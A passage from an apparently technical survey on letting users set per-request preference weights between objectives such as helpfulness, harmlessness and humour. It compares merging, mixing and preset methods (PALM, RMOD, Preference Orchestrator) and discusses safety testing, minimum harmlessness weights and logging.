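*Merge and Guide* tested mixing and plain merging as baselines for its own method, so its team had little reason to favour either. It used Llama 2 7B and the same reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as Shi and colleagues. The table also includes models retrained for individual settings, and Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which fine-tunes one model to follow numerical targets in its prompt. Each cell gives hypervolume, then the controllability score.

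| Method | Helpful, harmless | Helpful, humorous | Faithful, good summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing (MOD) | 6.220 / 1.000 | 8.224 / 1.000 | 2.020 / 0.982 |
| Plain merging | 6.053 / 1.000 | 8.538 / 1.000 | 2.048 / 0.909 |
| Bone Soup | 6.873 / 0.964 | 9.457 / 0.982 | 2.563 / 0.964 |
| Prompting (RiC) | 1.989 / 0.691 | 3.519 / 0.745 | 2.647 / 0.836 |
| Retraining | 5.841 / 0.933 | 8.386 / 1.000 | 2.032 / 0.933 |

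Mixing's hypervolume was 2.8% larger than merging's on the first pair of objectives, and 3.7% and 1.4% smaller on the other two pairs. The figures have no error bars, and differences this small could easily be noise.

The controllability scores are easier to interpret as counts. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, and the scores for mixing and merging are consistent with whole numbers of pairs out of 55. On summaries, mixing put one pair in the wrong order and merging put five. On the other two tasks, neither method made any errors. Both methods put the settings in nearly the right order, even though merging has no theoretical guarantee.

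These results are hard to reconcile with those of Shi and colleagues, who found that mixing clearly beat merging on every pair of assistant objectives. Both teams used the same base model and reward models, so the difference probably comes from how they trained their copies or generated the answers. A third comparison, the HoE tests on Llama 3.1 8B described in the section on adapters, supports mixing, since MOD scored higher than plain merging in all six cases. Overall, the evidence slightly favours mixing, but the advantage is small enough that a change in the training recipe could reverse it.

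Bone Soup had a larger hypervolume than either method on all three tasks, exceeding plain merging by 11% to 25%. Its controllability was slightly lower on the two assistant tasks, with one or two wrong pairs compared with none for plain merging. For a developer who can still choose how to train the copies, the training rewards may therefore matter more than whether to merge or mix.

Retraining's middling results are surprising, because it should be the standard that the other methods try to match. The number of settings probably explains part of this. Each setting needs its own training run, and the controllability scores are consistent with a test of six settings instead of eleven. Fewer points usually dominate a smaller region. Shi and colleagues compared the curves directly and found that mixing did worse than retraining at balancing harmlessness and humour, but generally better on summaries.

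Prompting gave much weaker control. RiC put 17 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order on the first task, 14 on the second and 9 on the third. On summaries it still had the largest hypervolume in the table. Like system B in the first example, it produced good trade-offs, but often under the wrong settings. *Merge and Guide* attributes the ordering errors to the difficulty language models have with small numerical differences in a prompt. A product that offers only a few named modes might have fewer of these errors because its settings would be further apart.

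### How far to trust the scores

All these results depend on reward models, and the ones for the assistant tasks are small. The helpfulness and harmlessness rewards come from versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. According to *Merge and Guide*, they match people's choices between two answers in 73% and 74% of test cases. The humour reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish jokes from other text. Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For example, if the harmlessness model gives high scores to short refusals, a higher preference weight for harmlessness may simply produce more of them.

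The objective-specific models also trained on the same rewards, so a high score partly measures how well they fit one particular reward model. *Merge and Guide* therefore used GPT-4 to compare answers from plain merging, and from one version of its own guided method, with answers from the starting model. The win rates followed the preference weights overall but not at every step, although both methods had scored a perfect 1.000 for helpfulness and harmlessness under the original reward models. The GPT-4 comparison did not include mixing.

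Another limitation is that the models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters, and most are from the Llama 2 generation. Larger models might follow small changes in the preference weights more smoothly, or they might respond less because all the copies are already good at every objective. A developer can test this with a fairly small experiment by running the intended models at about ten settings of the preference weights, scoring the answers with a grader not used in training, and plotting each reward against its weight.

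## What per-request control is worth and what limits it needs

Serving every user the same balance between objectives avoids the cost of per-request control, but gives worse answers to users who want a different balance. The value of per-request control is that loss in quality, averaged over all users. If the loss is small, or a few presets would remove most of it, a cheaper design is enough.

### What a single compromise costs

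Suppose a model's behaviour depends on one number x between 0 and 1, and two objectives have the rewards

r₁ = 1 − x²  and  r₂ = 1 − (1 − x)²

The first reward is highest at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. A user who gives the second objective a preference weight of w and the first 1 − w gets the weighted reward

(1 − w)r₁ + w r₂ = 1 − w + w² − (x − w)²

which is highest at x = w. If the server uses the setting v instead, the user loses (w − v)². A setting that is off by 0.1 costs only 0.01, while one that is off by 0.5 costs 0.25.

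If users' preference weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single setting is 0.5. It gives an average weighted reward of 0.75, a loss of 1/12 (about 0.083) from the 0.833 that full control would give. If the developer instead divides the range into k equal parts, puts a preset in the middle of each, and every user picks the nearest preset, the average loss is 1/(12k²).

| Presets | Settings | Average loss | Share of full control's value recovered |
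|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.0208 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.17, 0.5, 0.83 | 0.0093 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 0.0008 | 99% |

The position of the presets matters as much as their number. Three presets at 0, 0.5 and 1 recover only 75%. Two presets at 0 and 1, the two objective-specific models, recover nothing, because their average loss is 1/12, the same as that of a single compromise.

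The loss is quadratic because these rewards are smooth and nearly flat around each user's best setting. Real behaviour can change more abruptly. If a model switches from answering a question to refusing it at some setting, a small mismatch near that point can cause a large loss. The calculation also assumes that each setting suits the users who ask for it. A low controllability score would be evidence against this.

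### Clustered users and more objectives

In the example, the best single setting is the average of the users' preference weights, and its average loss is the variance of those weights. If all the weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a single setting loses only about 0.003, and per-request control is hardly worth building. If half the users want 0.2 and half want 0.8, a single setting loses 0.09, and offering two presets eliminates that loss.

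A low average loss can hide poor results for a minority of users. Suppose 95% of users want a setting of 0.5 and 5% want 1. A single setting of 0.5 gives an average loss of only 0.0125, but each user in the minority has a loss of 0.25. Adding a second preset at 1 would eliminate that loss.

How much users' preferences vary depends on the subject. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), a study of interfaces for personalising a chatbot, asked participants to report their own preferences. Their preferences about ambiance and cost were well spread over both ends of the scale, but they leaned toward Asian food for cuisine and toward adults for age. A developer could collect such reports before deciding how many presets to offer.

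More objectives require more presets. With three objectives, the possible preference weights form a triangle with one objective at each corner. If each reward falls with the squared distance from its corner, the loss is again the squared distance between what the user wants and what the server provides. The developer can reduce the average loss to a ninth by cutting the triangle into nine equal triangles and putting a preset in the middle of each. The same reduction takes three presets with two objectives, about 27 with four and about 81 with five, unless some objectives matter little or tend to rise and fall together.

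### Choosing presets for a real model

Real rewards do not follow a known formula, so a developer has to find good presets by testing. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, describe a method for this called PALM. It works with any procedure that produces a model for given preference weights, including retraining and runtime mixing. For every possible set of preference weights, PALM guarantees that at least one preset scores at least

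(1 − ε) × (best score the procedure can reach) − δ

where the score is the weighted reward minus any penalty for drift, and ε and δ are tolerances that depend on the method's parameters.

PALM starts with a grid of preference weights, obtains models for as few grid points as possible, and then discards any redundant models. It can skip grid points because the best possible score is a convex function of the preference weights, so between two known points the score never rises above the straight line joining them.

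In the example above, suppose the developer has trained models for w = 0, 0.5 and 1, whose best scores are 1, 0.75 and 1. At w = 0.25, the best score is at most halfway between 1 and 0.75, or 0.875. The first two models both score 0.75 there, which is at most about 14% below the best. If the tolerance is 15%, the developer can skip this point without knowing that the true optimum is 0.8125.

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of presets. For d objectives it is

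d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d−1)

where μ and α set the tolerances, and ε is at most 2μ. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 1,100 presets for two objectives and over 900,000 for three. It is this high partly because the proof cannot assume smooth rewards, so the loss it allows grows in proportion to the mismatch instead of its square.

In experiments, far fewer presets were enough. The table gives the largest loss over a set of test preference weights, as a percentage of the best score. Each cell lists the loss for PALM first, then the loss for evenly spaced presets.

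| Objectives | 1 preset | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, safe (mixing) | 44.5 / 60.6 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 1.0 | – | – |
| Brief, helpful (fine-tuning) | 7.8 / 9.6 | 2.5 / 10.4 | 2.3 / 4.5 | – | – | – |
| Helpful, harmless, humorous (mixing) | – | – | 3.5 / 5.0 | 3.4 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 13.7 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Four measures of answer quality (adapters) | – | 17.6 / 49.0 | 14.2 / 38.4 | 10.7 / 15.9 | 6.8 / 14.6 | – |

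With two objectives, three presets kept the worst loss below 3%. The worked example shows a similar pattern, with worst losses of 25%, 8.3% and 3.6% for one, two and three well-placed presets. With three or more objectives, the comparison method drew its presets at random from an even grid, so five presets could do worse than four.

PALM trained 11 or 12 models to arrive at five presets for the four quality measures, far fewer than the 14,911 points in its grid. With runtime mixing, each trial is only a test run with new preference weights, so the search takes much less compute.

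The same experiment suggests that serving many objectives does not always require many presets. The four measures came from a reward model that has 19. When Kim and colleagues tested the presets on preferences over all 19, the worst loss rose only from 17.6% to 20.6% with two presets and from 14.2% to 16.7% with three.

The results probably overstate somewhat how well presets perform, because the tests used new preference weights but the same text prompts as the search. In the mixing results, six presets for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had a worst loss of zero, to four decimal places, over 200 test weights. This is odd because six presets cannot be the ideal match for 200 different requests. Mixing at a user's exact preference weights probably does not always give that user the highest weighted reward, as the comparison by Shi and colleagues had already suggested.

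### Can users state their preference weights?

Full control has no loss in the example because the example assumes users know exactly what they want. If their stated preference weights contain errors, the loss is the square of the error. For users spread evenly between 0 and 1, control is better than a single compromise only if the typical error (the root mean square) is below 0.29. For users whose preferences all fall between 0.4 and 0.6, it has to be below about 0.06. The same test applies when software chooses the preference weights.

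Numbers are an awkward way to express a preference. Kim and colleagues point out that a user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may not get the behavior they intended from a model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. One reason is that the weights multiply rewards whose scales are arbitrary. If the scale of the harmlessness reward doubles, equal weights have the effect of 1/3 for helpfulness and 2/3 for harmlessness. Developers can reduce this problem by rescaling the rewards before training.

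Kim and colleagues suggest offering a menu of presets to people who cannot state their preference weights directly. The provider can show each preset's scores and some sample answers, so that users compare behaviour instead of weights.

Sliders can also help users get the text they want. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) turns phrases about tone, style or emphasis in a user's prompt into sliders, dropdown menus and toggles. Moving a control changes the probabilities of tokens during generation, and hovering over it highlights the parts of the text it influenced. In a user study, participants reached target preferences more precisely with these controls than with written prompts alone, and found the system more controllable. *DimSteer* (2026) also discovers ways a particular draft could vary and offers a slider for each, which could help writers who would not have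 thought to mention a quality they care about.

These tools mainly control style, which users can judge by reading the result. Harmlessness and accuracy are harder to judge, since a confident false answer may look as good as a true one. The fact that people can use a tone slider well is therefore weak evidence that they can set a sensible preference weight for accuracy.

### Inferring preference weights from the prompt

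The right balance also varies between requests from the same person. A joke for a birthday card and a question about drug doses need different preference weights, and few users would want to adjust a slider each time. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict preference weights from the prompt.

The training data consists of prompts with answers that people preferred. Several reward models score each preferred answer, and the method converts the scores into target preference weights:

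w_i = exp(r_i / τ) / (exp(r₁ / τ) + … + exp(r_K / τ))

where K is the number of objectives and τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. For scores of 2 and 1 with τ = 1, the targets are 0.73 and 0.27. With τ = 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.12.

A preferred answer's high scores are only a partial guide to what mattered for that prompt. An answer to a simple cooking question is almost always harmless, so it may score highly on harmlessness even though the user never considered it. The targets also depend on each reward model's zero point. Adding 1 to the second score in the example changes the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to equal values, so the developer has to put the scores on a common scale first.

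In the clearest test of the idea, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on rewards for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. One version weighted the rewards by the preferences predicted for each training prompt, and another weighted them equally. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, the first version had a win rate of 63.5% and the second 44.2%. But the model had scored 48.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the equal-weight version was a weak baseline. The best of the other training methods reached 62.0%. The experiment used the predictions only during training, and the finished model took no preference weights.

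Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. With fixed preference weights, the loss is at least proportional to the average squared distance between those weights and each prompt's ideal weights, the same pattern as in the worked example. The theorem also gives a lower limit on the adaptive method's loss, and that limit shrinks as training data grows. Because a lower limit cannot show that the loss is small, the theorem as printed does not prove that the adaptive method is better.

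Predicting preference weights from the prompt alone has another limit, because two users who send the same prompt get the same weights. A sensible product could use the predicted weights as a default and let users change them. Liu and colleagues propose such a default when users have stated no preference.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

Without reliable preference weights, the server can aim for an answer that does not fail badly on any objective. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RMOD. For each block of 16 tokens, the model writes 16 candidate continuations, and one value function per objective predicts the reward that the finished answer would earn. RMOD searches for the preference weights that make the candidates score worst, and keeps the candidate with the highest score under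 those weights.

Suppose candidate A has predicted rewards of 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and candidate B has 2.5 for both. Equal preference weights favour A, which averages 3 against B's 2.5. The least favourable weights put all the weight on harmlessness, where the average reward across the two candidates is lower than for helpfulness, so RMOD picks B.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and an answer won if its lower rating beat the lower rating of the original model's answer. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same kind of search with equal preference weights. With about 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.5 points could be chance. RMOD's advantage was larger when the reward models scored the answers. With five objectives, equal weights reduced safety while improving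 the other objectives, whereas RMOD improved safety.

RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, at most 4.5% longer than searching with fixed preference weights. But the original model took 0.32 seconds, so the search makes generation about ten times slower. A model trained to imitate RMOD's answers was as fast as the original and had a 57.9% win rate, which makes it the more practical choice for a busy server.

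Results got worse for both RMOD and equal weights as the number of objectives rose toward ten. RMOD also needs comparable reward scales, since otherwise the "worst" objective may just be the one whose reward model gives the lowest scores. It doesn't account for what users want, even when they know, so someone who asks for a blunt review of a manuscript may get a polite one.

### Controls in existing products

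*Merge and Guide* gives two examples of controls that companies have offered to users. Bing's AI chat let users choose more accurate, more balanced or more creative answers. Google's Gemini API lets developers limit how many tokens the model can use for reasoning before it answers.

Neither example shows that a company uses merging or runtime mixing. A provider could implement named styles with different instructions, as Cohere does for Command A's safety modes, or with different sampling settings or separate models.

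These controls are also easier to understand than preference weights. Bing's had three named options, and in the worked example three options recovered 89% of the value of control. A reasoning budget is continuous, but it has a natural unit, and developers can see how it affects speed and cost.

### Every setting needs testing

A safety test at one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave at another. In their experiment with helpfulness and safety, Kim and colleagues asked a model whether killing animals for fun is wrong. With all the preference weight on helpfulness, the model answered that it depends on one's perspective. With all the weight on safety, it answered that killing animals for fun is not wrong, and with equal weights it gave nearly the same text. But at 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.30 for safety, it answered that killing animals for fun is generally wrong. Tests at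 only the two extremes and the midpoint would not have predicted this answer.

The number of tests grows with the number of settings. To be 95% confident that a model gives a certain kind of bad answer less than once in 1,000 prompts, a developer needs about 3,000 test answers with no failures. Three presets need about 9,000 answers, and the grid of 66 settings described earlier needs about 198,000.

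Letting users choose the setting also gives a persistent user more attempts at getting a harmful answer. If a harmful request has a 1% chance of succeeding at each setting, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it succeeds at one or more of 66 settings is about 48%. If the same requests succeed at every setting, the chance stays at 1%. Related models probably fall in between, so developers should test how often a request refused at one setting succeeds at another.

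A server should reject negative preference weights, because Shi and colleagues found that answers became more harmful as they moved the preference weight on harmlessness further below zero. The server has to check the weights in the user's request rather than the merging coefficients, because Bone Soup can turn ordinary requests into negative coefficients.

### A minimum for safety and the case for choice

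An operator can also limit the allowed preference weights. Suppose the second objective in the worked example is harmlessness and the operator requires a weight of at least 0.3. If the server raises lower requests to 0.3 and leaves the others alone, the average loss is 0.009, about a tenth of the loss from a single compromise. If it rescales all requests to fit between 0.3 and 1, the average loss is 0.03, because almost every user gets a setting they did not ask for.

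A minimum preference weight for harmlessness does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, because the same weights can produce different harmlessness scores, as the comparison of mixing and merging showed. The operator can instead allow only settings that pass a fixed set of safety tests. A separate filter that works the same way at every setting adds protection against harmful answers that the tests missed. Another option is to fix the harmlessness weight and let users divide the rest among objectives such as brevity and humour.

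The main argument for a fixed minimum is that users' choices can harm other people, while the calculation in this section includes only the user's own gains and losses. A request for less humour affects only the user, but an answer that helps someone commit fraud harms a third party who had no say in the setting. Users may also lower the harmlessness weight to avoid one annoying refusal without realising that the change affects every later answer.

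The argument for user choice is that a single cautious default also has drawbacks for people with good reasons to want something else. A nurse may need a direct answer about an overdose, and a novelist may need a convincing villain. In the example, users who want no weight on harmlessness lose 0.09 under the minimum of 0.3, slightly more than the average user loses with no control. A developer's default is also a value judgement, and an adjustable setting at least makes that judgement visible. Software that infers a user's preferences may get them wrong, and Son and colleagues cite research showing that demographic information does not necessarily predict what an individual wants.

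The two positions conflict less in practice than in principle, because most requests carry little risk. An operator can offer a wide range of settings for tone, length and humour and a narrower range for harmlessness, with broader access for verified professionals. Choosing the minimum harmlessness setting is harder, and reward scores cannot determine it because they do not measure harm to other people.

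Whatever range of preference weights an operator allows, it needs to record the weights used for each request, because a developer investigating a complaint cannot reproduce the answer without them. The log should include the model versions, any weights that software inferred, and any adjustment the server made to the request. If the balance shifts during an answer, as in *MATO*, the log should have enough detail to reconstruct those changes. But a history of someone's settings can reveal personal information, and a low harmlessness weight is not evidence of bad intent. Operators should tell users what they record, delete the records after a fixed period, and use figures combined across users for routine monitoring.
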